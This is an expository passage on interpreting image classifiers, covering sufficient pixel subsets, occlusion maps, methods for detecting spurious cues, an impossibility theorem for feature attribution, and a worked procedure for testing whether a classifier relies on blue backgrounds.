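The researchers also asked four people to classify 100 of the pictures, ten from each class, all of which the networks had classified correctly and confidently. The participants' average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People classify about 94% of complete CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

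### The argument for overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that contain nothing meaningful to people. Their argument runs:

1. A few pixels are enough for a confident prediction.
2. People can't recognise the object from those pixels.
3. A new network can learn the classes from such pixels alone and generalise to test pictures. The pixels therefore contain a real statistical pattern in the data set, not just a quirk of one overconfident network.
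4. A classifier trained only for accuracy can therefore base its decisions on patterns without meaning to people, and its test accuracy won't reveal this.

The claim that a few pixels are enough holds only when the mean colour fills the other 95% of the picture, and the networks never saw such pictures in training. Their accuracy on random subsets was almost exactly 10%, which is what a network scores on ten equally common classes if it gives nearly every picture the same label. The fill seems to dominate the network's response, and the search then finds pixels that overcome it. Carter and colleagues distinguish their subsets from adversarial examples (pictures altered to fool a network) because the subsets consist of unmodified pixels. But only the 51 visible pixels are unmodified, and the search has replaced the other 973 with the mean colour. With half a million passes per picture, the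 search has many chances to exploit a network's odd reactions to nearly grey images. If it does exploit them, we would expect the subsets to transfer poorly between two ResNet18s, as they did.

The 94.76% accuracy is also weak evidence of how informative 51 pixels are in themselves. At each step, the search preserves the class that the network has already predicted. If ResNet18 mistakes a frog for a cat, the search keeps the pixels that support "cat". As long as the search succeeds, accuracy on the selected pixels must therefore follow accuracy on full pictures, so the figure shows that the search nearly always succeeds. Carter and colleagues had a good reason to preserve the predicted class, since selecting pixels to support the true class would have given away the answer for misclassified pictures.

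Retraining is their best reply, because a new network doesn't share the old one's quirks. The random subsets give it some support, since new networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy on them even though the pixels' positions carry no information about the class. Even 51 pixels therefore contain a good deal of evidence. New networks reached 92% to 95% on the selected subsets, but the positions of those pixels depend on the first network's prediction and may therefore carry the label, as masks can in other retraining tests.

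Results with mixed architectures make it more likely that the choice of pixels passes on the selecting network's predictions. ResNet20 reached 92.52% when trained on full images, but 94.88% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had selected. This gain is otherwise hard to explain, because ResNet20 is the smaller network and had only a twentieth of the pixels. ResNet18 fell to 92.53% on the pixels that ResNet20 had selected, almost exactly ResNet20's accuracy on full images. The pixels selected by VGG16 fit this pattern less well, with 92.05% for ResNet20 and 92.57% for ResNet18. Carter and colleagues instead interpret these results as evidence that the selected pixels contain a valid signal for any architecture. Training a network on the positions alone, with every selected pixel painted white, would help to decide between the two explanations.

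On ImageNet, the selection matters much less. An Inception v3 network trained and tested on a selected 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% on full pictures. With a random 10%, it reached 64.5%. When the correct class only had to be among the network's five best guesses, the random pixels did slightly better than the selected ones (85.4% against 83.7%). Much of the accuracy on selected pixels therefore comes from the redundancy of photographs rather than from the selection.

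The human test can't establish that the pixels are meaningless, because people may also fail when they see too few pixels of a meaningful pattern. They would probably not recognise a cat from 51 pixels scattered over its face, which together cover about the same area as a 7 by 7 square. The participants also had no practice with such pictures. They classified only selected subsets, so there is no human result for random pixels to compare with the networks' results.

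Carter and colleagues have evidence that overconfidence is only part of the explanation for these small subsets. They rescaled the networks' logits so that confidence matched accuracy more closely, then repeated the search. The average subset grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture for ResNet18, and from 2.4% to 2.9% for ResNet20. It grew to 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 pictures still reached the 0.99 threshold. Misclassified pictures also had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. Lower confidence on the misclassified pictures should have made their subsets larger, so small subsets may be connected with real errors.

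Averaging the outputs of several networks enlarged the subsets, and so did hiding a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing. Hiding pixels also improved accuracy on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures by 5 to 6 percentage points and reduced it on clean pictures by 1 to 3. The researchers suggest that hiding pixels disrupts the spurious patterns. But it also trains the network on images that contain the fill, which could change the size of the subsets by itself.

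The experiments show that a network with 95% accuracy can be 99% confident about a picture that is almost entirely grey, so high confidence does not guarantee that a recognisable object is visible. The experiments leave open whether the network relies on the same pixels when it classifies the full picture.

### Sufficient pixels may not be the ones a classifier relies on

Suppose a classifier chooses between "horse" and "ship". Every visible brown pixel adds 0.1 to the log-odds of "horse", every other visible pixel subtracts 0.03, and hidden pixels add nothing. A picture has 300 brown pixels and 724 others.

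| Visible pixels | Log-odds of "horse" | Probability of "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 8.28 | 0.9997 |
| 51 brown pixels | 5.10 | 0.994 |
| 51 random pixels (15 brown, 36 others) | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| All except 51 brown pixels | 3.18 | 0.96 |

Backward selection on this picture would hide the other colours first, and confidence would rise above its original level, as it did in the CIFAR-10 experiment. It would end with a scatter of brown dots that nobody could recognise as a horse. The dots are sufficient at the 0.99 threshold, but the classifier gives them no special role, since any 46 brown pixels would do. The picture contains six sufficient subsets that share no pixels. The classifier's rule is still easy to understand, because it only weighs brown pixels against all the others, so a comprehensible rule can produce a sufficient subset that people can't recognise.

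A simple check is to hide only the selected pixels. If the score hardly changes, the prediction doesn't depend on those pixels in particular, though the classifier may still use them along with others that carry the same evidence.

The search method also affects which pixels end up in the subset. For ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues traced this to how their program broke ties between pixels with equal scores. When they broke ties at random, the cluster for the same network moved towards the centre. A faster search, which uses gradients to decide which pixels to hide, produced subsets concentrated near the edges of CIFAR-10 images.

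They argue that all these subsets are valid because each one passes the threshold. This is correct as a claim about sufficiency, but if all of them are valid, a subset's position is poor evidence of where the network usually finds its information. The same problem affects their conclusion that an ImageNet classifier relies heavily on backgrounds. The gradient-based search found sufficient pixels near the borders of many ImageNet pictures, and in a picture of a pizza it found them on the plate and table rather than the pizza. The classifier can evidently use those pixels, but the search might have found others on the pizza.

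### Several sufficient subsets in one picture

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched directly for alternative subsets. They divided each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches and counted a set of patches as sufficient if it kept at least 90% of the original probability. The patches are much larger than single pixels, so the results are less likely to depend on scattered dots. Their beam search added one patch at a time to each set and kept up to 15 of the highest-scoring sets at each step.

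For a VGG network, about 80% of the images had a sufficient subset of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the image. The search found an average of 1.87 subsets per image when subsets could not share any patches, and 4.51 when two subsets could share one patch. The 1.87 average is hard to reconcile with the paper's more detailed breakdown, which lists only one subset for 79% of the images and two or more entirely separate subsets for a little under a fifth. The search can miss subsets, so the true share of images with two or more may be higher.

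The researchers display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. It starts with up to three sufficient subsets that overlap as little as possible. Below each subset, the graph shows what remains after each patch is removed, with the new probability, and continues until the probability falls below 40%. In one example, the network misclassified a seashore as a shopping cart. A fence and its reflection together gave "shopping cart" a probability of over 83%, and the fence alone gave 52%, so the reflection added to the evidence from the fence, though it wasn't enough by itself.

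In one test, 60 students saw two partly hidden versions of a picture and had to predict which the classifier would score higher. Those given a structured attention graph answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average. Those given a single heat map averaged 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the method, which is barely better than guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the heat maps gave no significant improvement over having no explanation. The questions favoured the graphs, which directly show scores for partly hidden pictures, and neither heat map was made by hiding one block at a time. Even so, a single map is evidently a poor guide to what happens when several regions are hidden.

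### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jiang applied a similar search to 5,000 ImageNet pictures to compare types of network, filling the hidden areas with a blurred copy of the picture. The last column of the table counts the smaller sets, made by removing patches from sufficient subsets, that kept at least half of the original probability.

| Network | Sufficient subsets per picture | Patches per subset | Smaller sets that keep half the probability |
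|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, an older convolutional network | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, the same design with newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with features borrowed from transformers | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network | 12.59 | 5.50 | 254 |

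Jiang describes two ways that networks respond to missing evidence. A disjunctive network can classify an image from any of several small subsets of patches, but its confidence drops quickly if a subset loses a patch. A compositional network builds its confidence from many patches, so losing one lowers it only a little. LeViT-256 is a clear example of a disjunctive network, and Swin-T of a compositional one. A single-block map of a disjunctive network is more likely to be blank, because hiding one block can leave another subset intact. The map of a compositional network is more likely to show small values spread over many blocks.

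The type of normalisation mattered more than whether a network used convolution or attention. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal activity separately for each channel, while layer normalisation rescales it across channels. When Jiang switched from layer to batch normalisation, the number of smaller sets fell from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin-T. These are trends over thousands of images, and either kind of network can behave either way on a particular image.

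The comparison depends partly on the fill. With grey instead of blur, ResNet50 needed 7.65 patches and Swin-T needed 6.99, reversing the order found with blur. Swin-T still had far more of the smaller sets, 1,374 against 234, although its count had dropped by about 80%.

### What "missing" means on CIFAR-10

Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficiency by what happens to the pixels outside the subset. A subset has baseline sufficiency if the predicted class stays the same when those pixels are set to a fixed value, such as 0. It has probabilistic sufficiency if the class stays the same with high probability when those pixels take random values, and robust sufficiency if the class stays the same for every change to them within a given range. None of the three requires 99% confidence.

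The researchers trained ResNet18 networks to output a subset together with each prediction. Training penalised large subsets and predictions that changed when the other pixels did. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the results were:

| Pixels outside the subset | Average subset size | Subsets that kept the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | 50.8% of the picture | 89.77% |
| Random, over the whole range | 50.75% | 15.95% |
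| Random, within 0.12 of their original values | 9.40% | 87.92% |
| Changed by an attack, within 0.12 of their original values | 12.99% | 90.43% |

The 12.99% means that an attack restricted to the other pixels usually failed to change the prediction. It doesn't mean that the network could recognise a picture from 13% of its pixels, because the rest of the picture stays clearly visible under changes of at most 0.12. Each row also describes a separately trained network, so the table doesn't show how the subsets of one fixed classifier change with the fill. The two sizes near 50% may partly reflect a training problem. In the researchers' tests on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, subsets stayed at about half the picture when the pressure to shrink them was too weak.

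The MNIST tests also show that pixel subsets chosen to meet one definition of sufficiency can fail badly under another. Subsets from a network trained for robust sufficiency kept the prediction for 99.28% of pictures when the other pixels were attacked, but for only 11.82% when the other pixels were set to 0.

Subset size also depends on the unit of selection. When Bassan and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 network select blocks of 2 by 2 pixels instead of single pixels, the average robust subset grew from 12.99% to 22.93% of the image. They had not tuned the training for blocks, so better settings might reduce the difference.

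## From a map to a claim about the classifier's reasons

A block-occlusion map and a sufficient subset both describe how a classifier responds to altered copies of one picture. People usually want a broader conclusion, and they tend to reach it quickly. They reason that the block over the wing has a high value, so the wing mattered, so the classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. The full argument has five steps, which the table applies to block C2 of the invented aeroplane picture. This block shows part of the wing and has a contribution of 0.134.

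| Step | Claim | What the step assumes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covering C2 with grey lowered the probability of "airplane" by 0.134. | The program works. | Run it again. |
| 2 | The fall came from losing what C2 showed. | The grey square had no effect of its own. | Use other fills. |
| 3 | The wing was the part of C2 that mattered. | The sky in the same block had no effect. | Hide the wing's pixels and the sky's pixels separately. |
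| 4 | The classifier responded to the wing as a wing. | A patch with the same colour or the same straight edge would not have worked as well. | Change one property at a time. |
| 5 | The classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. | The same holds in other pictures, and other parts matter less. | Test many pictures, including aeroplanes with no visible wing and birds with spread wings. |

Only the first step is a measurement. Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four later steps, given the ones before it, should be only 41% sure of the conclusion. In this example, the last step is weak even if the map is taken at face value, because the tail's contribution is more than twice the wing's. A low value is even weaker evidence that the classifier did not use a region, because a map can be blank when several blocks carry the same evidence.

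### Where the evidence is and what it is

Block C2 shows a light grey shape with a long straight edge, a smooth surface and a strong contrast with the sky. A classifier that used any one of these properties could give the block a contribution of 0.134. Smaller blocks give a more precise location but still don't show which property the classifier used, because even a 2 by 2 block on the wing's edge contains both the colours and the edge.

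Editing the image can separate the effects of the wing's colour, outline and surface texture. Repainting the wing red at the same brightness keeps its outline, so a lower score would suggest that the classifier uses colour. If the score falls when the edge is made ragged but the colours are kept, that would suggest it uses the outline. If neither edit lowers the score, the classifier may be using the texture, or either colour or outline may be enough on its own.

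A map may also fail to show why the classifier chose one class rather than another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, the first for "Siberian husky" and the second for "transverse flute". Both maps mark the dog, and they look essentially the same. A user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing because it marks the dog.

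The choice of score determines whether occlusion can produce such a pair. Probabilities sum to 1 for the original picture and for every altered copy, so each block's contributions to all the classes sum to 0. If a block supports one class, it must count against at least one other. With only two classes, the signed maps are exact opposites, so plotting absolute values makes them identical. Logits have no fixed sum, so a block can support both classes. If hiding a dog's face lowers the "dog" logit from 8 to 5 and the "ship" logit from 1 to −2, the face has a contribution of +3 on both maps. Making a second map for a class plainly absent from the picture, on the same colour scale, would reveal such shared contributions.

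### Cases in which maps led to the cue

A map can still suggest a hypothesis that nobody had considered. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example. Heatmaps of some horse photographs highlighted a source tag in the corner, and the researchers edited the images to test whether the tag affected the label. With the tag removed, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and with the tag pasted onto a picture of a car, it labelled the picture "horse". These heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, but the same reasoning would apply to occlusion maps.

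More recent work tries to replace the inspection of single maps with a number. Kang and colleagues, who removed the tokens of vision transformers one at a time, compared the influence of tokens inside and outside the hand-drawn box around the object. One of their two indices is

largest influence of any token outside the box / largest influence of any token inside it

The other measure uses average influences instead of the largest ones. A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence than the object. The researchers left out 11,221 ImageNet validation pictures whose bounding boxes covered nearly the whole picture. They tested three transformers with the same architecture. One learned from labels from the start, while the other two first trained without labels, one with DINO and the other with MAE. All three classified 26,317 of the remaining pictures correctly, and at least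 one misclassified the other 12,458.

| Index | Pictures | Labels only | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest influence | All three correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Largest influence | At least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Average influence | All three correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Average influence | At least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The differences between training methods are informative because the pictures and the architecture were the same. Kang and colleagues also conclude that misclassified pictures show more reliance on irrelevant features, but the table only partly supports this. The average index is lower for misclassified pictures in two of the three transformers. The rise in the other index comes mainly from small objects. For the transformer trained only with labels, it rose from 0.88 to 1.63 when the box covered at most 40 tokens, but fell from 0.51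 to 0.39 when the box covered 121 to 160.

High values led Kang and colleagues to some photographs in which the most influential tokens covered a watermark, but also to cases that are harder to call spurious. For the transformer trained only with labels, "space bar" had the highest average value among correctly classified pictures, at 4.99. The box around a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, which is closely related to it. After looking through several hundred pictures with high values, they found badly drawn boxes, tiny objects, people next to sports equipment, and pairs of classes that look almost alike. They acknowledge that the index measures reliance on the area outside the annotation, which is only a proxy for reliance on a spurious cue. Pasting the watermarks into other pictures, as with the horse tag, would test whether they change the label.

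### Testing a named suspicion over a whole data set

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, start from a suspected cue, such as gender, instead of looking for one. Their method, OSCAR, compares three networks. The first is the network being examined, such as one that decides whether a person has blond hair. The second does the same task but was trained on data balanced for the suspected cue. The third predicts the cue itself.

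1. Make an attribution map of every test picture for each network.
2. Divide the maps into regions and rank the regions of each map by their average value.
3. For each network, take the median rank of each region over all the pictures.
4. Use the balanced network's ranks to predict those of the other two, and correlate what is left over.

The result is a partial correlation. If it is high, the examined network and the attribute predictor are sensitive to the same regions more than the task itself explains.

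For the blond-hair task, the examined network's 10,000 training pictures included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The researchers built similar imbalances between sex and disease into sets of chest X-rays and brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. For comparison, the researchers added counterexamples to the training data in steps, until 40% of the pictures went against the association. The correlation turned negative for the faces and fell towards 0 for the X-rays. The measure therefore responds to the imbalance that creates the shortcut.

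They also intervened in the networks at test time, reducing the weight of regions that OSCAR had linked to gender and increasing the weight of regions linked to the task. In a ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the same weights were moved to the wrong places, accuracy averaged 21.1%. This is good evidence that OSCAR had located the right regions in the face images. The X-ray results were much weaker, with a rise from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and a fall from 34.6% to 33.4% in another.

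OSCAR used Grad-CAM maps by default but accepts any attribution method, so block-occlusion maps could replace them. CIFAR-10 would be a poor fit because OSCAR assumes that a region shows roughly the same thing in every picture. That is true of cropped faces, but an aeroplane in CIFAR-10 can be anywhere in the frame. The user also has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it.

### Cues that nobody suspects

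Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the case where the user does not already suspect a spurious cue. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class.

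To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to pictures without it that the network had assigned to other classes. The network's spurious score is the share of these pictures that switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They tested six explanation methods. Four were gradient-based attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The others were TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and a ranking of the training pictures by influence. They did not test occlusion. For the attribution methods, they compared maps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The table gives the range over the four methods for the hospital tag.

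| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Dog photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged picture: map against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network, tagged picture: map against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Untagged picture: spurious network's map against normal network's map | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps marked the tag when it was present. The second row is more worrying because, on the dog photographs, the maps marked the tag about as clearly for a network that did not use it as for one that relied on it.

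Adebayo and colleagues interpret the last row as a failure to warn the user. By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate only weak similarity, so several methods gave visibly different maps for the two networks. But an engineer with only one network can't make this comparison, and even with two, a difference between their maps of an untagged picture wouldn't lead the engineer to suspect a tag. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

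Some of this also applies to occlusion. A block-occlusion map of an untagged X-ray can't show that the classifier relies on tags, because there is no tag to cover. A map might show that a blurred background matters, but not that the blur is why it matters. The false alarms are less likely with occlusion, because if the network ignores a tag, covering it should change the score only through the effect of the fill.

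The general conclusion is open to dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

### What people conclude from maps

The same study by Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network that relied on a spurious cue, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. With the maps, it was still 3 when the researchers had told participants that spurious cues were possible. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had received this warning and saw TCAV results. The maps made people more hesitant about a bad classifier, but didn't lead them to reject it.

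An earlier experiment was more encouraging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, used a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. Graduate students who had taken a machine learning course judged it from ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The ten included a husky on snow that the classifier called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The paper concludes, with a caution about the small sample, that the explanations helped people see when and why not to trust the classifier.

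The students had an easier task than the participants in the later study, because snow fills a large area and is easy to name. The paper bases its statement of the classifier's criterion on LIME's maps and on predictions for 60 additional pictures. On those pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

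Asking people to predict a classifier's answers is a better test than asking how much they trust it, because a map can raise people's trust even when they learn nothing from it. In Shitole and colleagues' prediction test, students given a single heat map did barely better than guessing. None of these three studies used single-block occlusion maps, so they are only indirect evidence about how people read such maps.

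### Two collections of brain scans

Researchers can over-read maps too. In *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations*, Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues (2025) trained networks on scans of glucose use in the brain from ADNI, a largely North American collection, and tested them on patients of FLENI, an institute in Buenos Aires. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random person without it. In its best setting, their Inception network had an AUC of 0.96 on ADNI, and 0.82 and 0.73 on two sets of FLENI scans.

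Massaroli and colleagues made occlusion maps of representative scans with the Inception network. The ADNI maps had stronger and more concentrated values, while the FLENI maps were more diffuse and marked different regions. They suggest that the differences probably reflect both the populations and how each group's scans were acquired, and they take the maps as further support for validating models across populations.

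The maps do support a narrow claim, that the network's output depended on different areas in those particular scans. They can't show that differences between patient populations were the reason, because too much else differed:

- The ADNI scans have 96 slices and a resolution of 1.5 mm in every direction. The FLENI scans have 47 slices, 3.27 mm apart.
- The ADNI labels come from clinical diagnoses. The labels for the FLENI scans in the figure come from the brain images themselves.
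- The ADNI maps cover three diagnoses and the FLENI maps two, so only the Alzheimer's maps explain the same class.
- A network that is less certain about a scan can have different contributions for that reason alone, because of saturation.

In the paper's own results, one change to the processing raised the Inception network's AUC on the larger FLENI set from 0.68 to 0.82 but made almost no difference on ADNI. The change was to adjust the brightness of each scan separately instead of using one adjustment for all.

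The input format may also affect the maps. The Inception network takes 16 slices arranged in a 4 by 4 grid, and neighbouring slices probably show much of the same abnormality. Hiding it in one slice leaves it visible in the next, which could make a map look faint or scattered.

A fairer comparison would reduce ADNI scans to FLENI's resolution and make new maps for many patients. If these maps were also diffuse, the lower resolution would be enough to explain the difference. It would also help to know how much the maps vary among ADNI patients. The fall in AUC, which doesn't depend on the maps, is much better evidence that the network transfers poorly.

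### Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what anyone can infer from certain attributions. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions of all features add up to the score of the input minus the average score over a baseline, such as a black picture or the training data.
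- A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP, which computes Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns small changes. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter, and has to decide from the attributions alone. The specificity is the rate at which the user is guaranteed to be right about models whose score stays the same. The sensitivity is the guaranteed rate for models whose score changes in some specified way. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its output,

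specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5 each, so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof uses the fact that a complete attribution depends on the model's score at the baseline, which is usually far from the picture being explained. One can therefore change the model's scores far from the picture to give the attribution any desired value, without changing how the model behaves near the picture. As a result, two models can have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the picture.

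The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must put some weight outside the range the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include the bent ones, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. The theorem is about the worst case, but the networks trained on real data in the paper's experiments were no easier to read. The researchers trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with about 80% accuracy, and used attributions to predict whether small changes to single pixels would affect the output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to guessing.

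The theorem is about what a user can learn from an attribution result. Sarpong and Commey summarise it instead as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP satisfies both requirements.

Single-block occlusion is linear in this sense but not complete. In the example of the cat's two ears, the separate contributions added up to 0 or 2, although hiding both ears lowered the score by 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to single-block maps.

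A similar weakness is easy to demonstrate, though. Suppose an analyst fades a block gradually from its original content to the fill, and three invented classifiers respond as follows:

| Classifier | Original | 10% faded | 50% faded | Fully replaced | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Peaked | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

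The contribution is the same in all three cases, but a slight fade lowers the first score, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third. A contribution measures only what happens to the score when this fill replaces this block. It can't establish with certainty a claim about the classifier's criterion, because such a claim also covers many other changes.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make attributions to individual features fail. It also shows that attributions to groups of features can avoid this failure, which gives some theoretical support for testing related blocks together.

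Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. They show that n random tests of a feature never raise a false alarm, and detect a real effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

Here ε is the smallest change in the score that matters, δ is the size of the change to the feature, and L is the greatest rate at which the score can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five tests detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, and the estimate for a watermark of ten pixels is roughly 20,000. An analyst with a specific hypothesis needs fewer runs, because they can change all the relevant pixels together.

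### Testing "blue background means aeroplane"

Suppose a few CIFAR-10 maps have high values over the sky, and an analyst suspects that the classifier uses blue backgrounds to recognise aeroplanes. The following procedure tests the suspicion directly:

1. State the criterion in words that could turn out to be wrong. For example: "If the background turns blue and nothing else changes, the classifier is more likely to answer 'airplane', whatever the object." Define "blue" as a range of hues, and the background as everything outside a hand-drawn outline of the object.
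2. Predict the results on new pictures, and write the predictions down. Birds against blue sky should have higher airplane scores than birds among leaves.
3. Edit only the property in question. Change the hue of every background pixel to blue, but keep its brightness and leave the object alone.
4. Make a control edit that disturbs the picture as much but should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. Here, change the hue to green.
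5. Repeat both edits on many pictures chosen at random.
6. Report the share of pictures that behaved as predicted, with a margin of error, next to the share for the control.

The comparison in step 2 is easy but inconclusive, because birds against the sky are often in flight, so their shape may also resemble an aeroplane's. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) lists stronger tests for reliance on backgrounds, including changing the background, removing or changing the object, and combining objects and backgrounds from different classes. However, pasting in a new background changes both colour and texture, so it can't confirm a hypothesis about colour alone.

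To separate the two, the analyst can also replace the background with plain blue and with plain green. Suppose the test uses 100 birds and 100 frogs that the classifier labels correctly, none of them on a blue or green background. Three invented classifiers might give these results:

| Edit to the background | Uses blue | Uses smooth backgrounds | Uses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue hue, texture kept | 61% | 4% | 2% |
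| Green hue, texture kept | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Plain blue | 74% | 55% | 6% |
| Plain green | 5% | 52% | 5% |

Each figure is the share of the 200 pictures that switched to "airplane". Adebayo and colleagues calculate their spurious score the same way. The first two classifiers could have produced the same map, with high values over a clear blue sky. An analyst who tested only plain blue backgrounds would have concluded that both relied on blue.

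For the first classifier, the margin of error on 61% is about 7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 200)). The analyst can report that a blue background changed 61% of these pictures to "airplane", compared with 3% for a green one. That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that a blue background always produces the label "airplane", since the other 39% kept their labels or switched to another class. Smaller effects may leave the label unchanged, so the analyst should also report the average change in log-odds.

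The green control also helps show whether flaws in the edit caused the label changes. At 32 by 32 pixels, many pixels along an object's border mix the object with its background, so recolouring leaves an unnatural rim. The green version has a similar rim, so if the rim caused the label changes, green would change about as many labels as blue.

The reverse edit tests whether the classifier needs blue to give a correct answer. If the analyst turns the blue sky green in 200 aeroplane pictures and only 12% lose the label, the classifier can recognise most aeroplanes without a blue background, even though blue is enough to cause many errors.

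Running the edits takes little compute. Five versions of each of 200 pictures take 1,000 passes, fewer than the 1,244 needed for the full series of block sizes and shifts on one picture. Most of the work is in drawing the 200 outlines.

The pictures that went against the prediction deserve as much attention as the overall share. If 95 of the 100 birds but only 27 of the 100 frogs switched to "airplane", the total would still be 61%. The analyst might then revise the criterion to "a small object on a blue background", and would have to test the new criterion on pictures that were not used to devise it.
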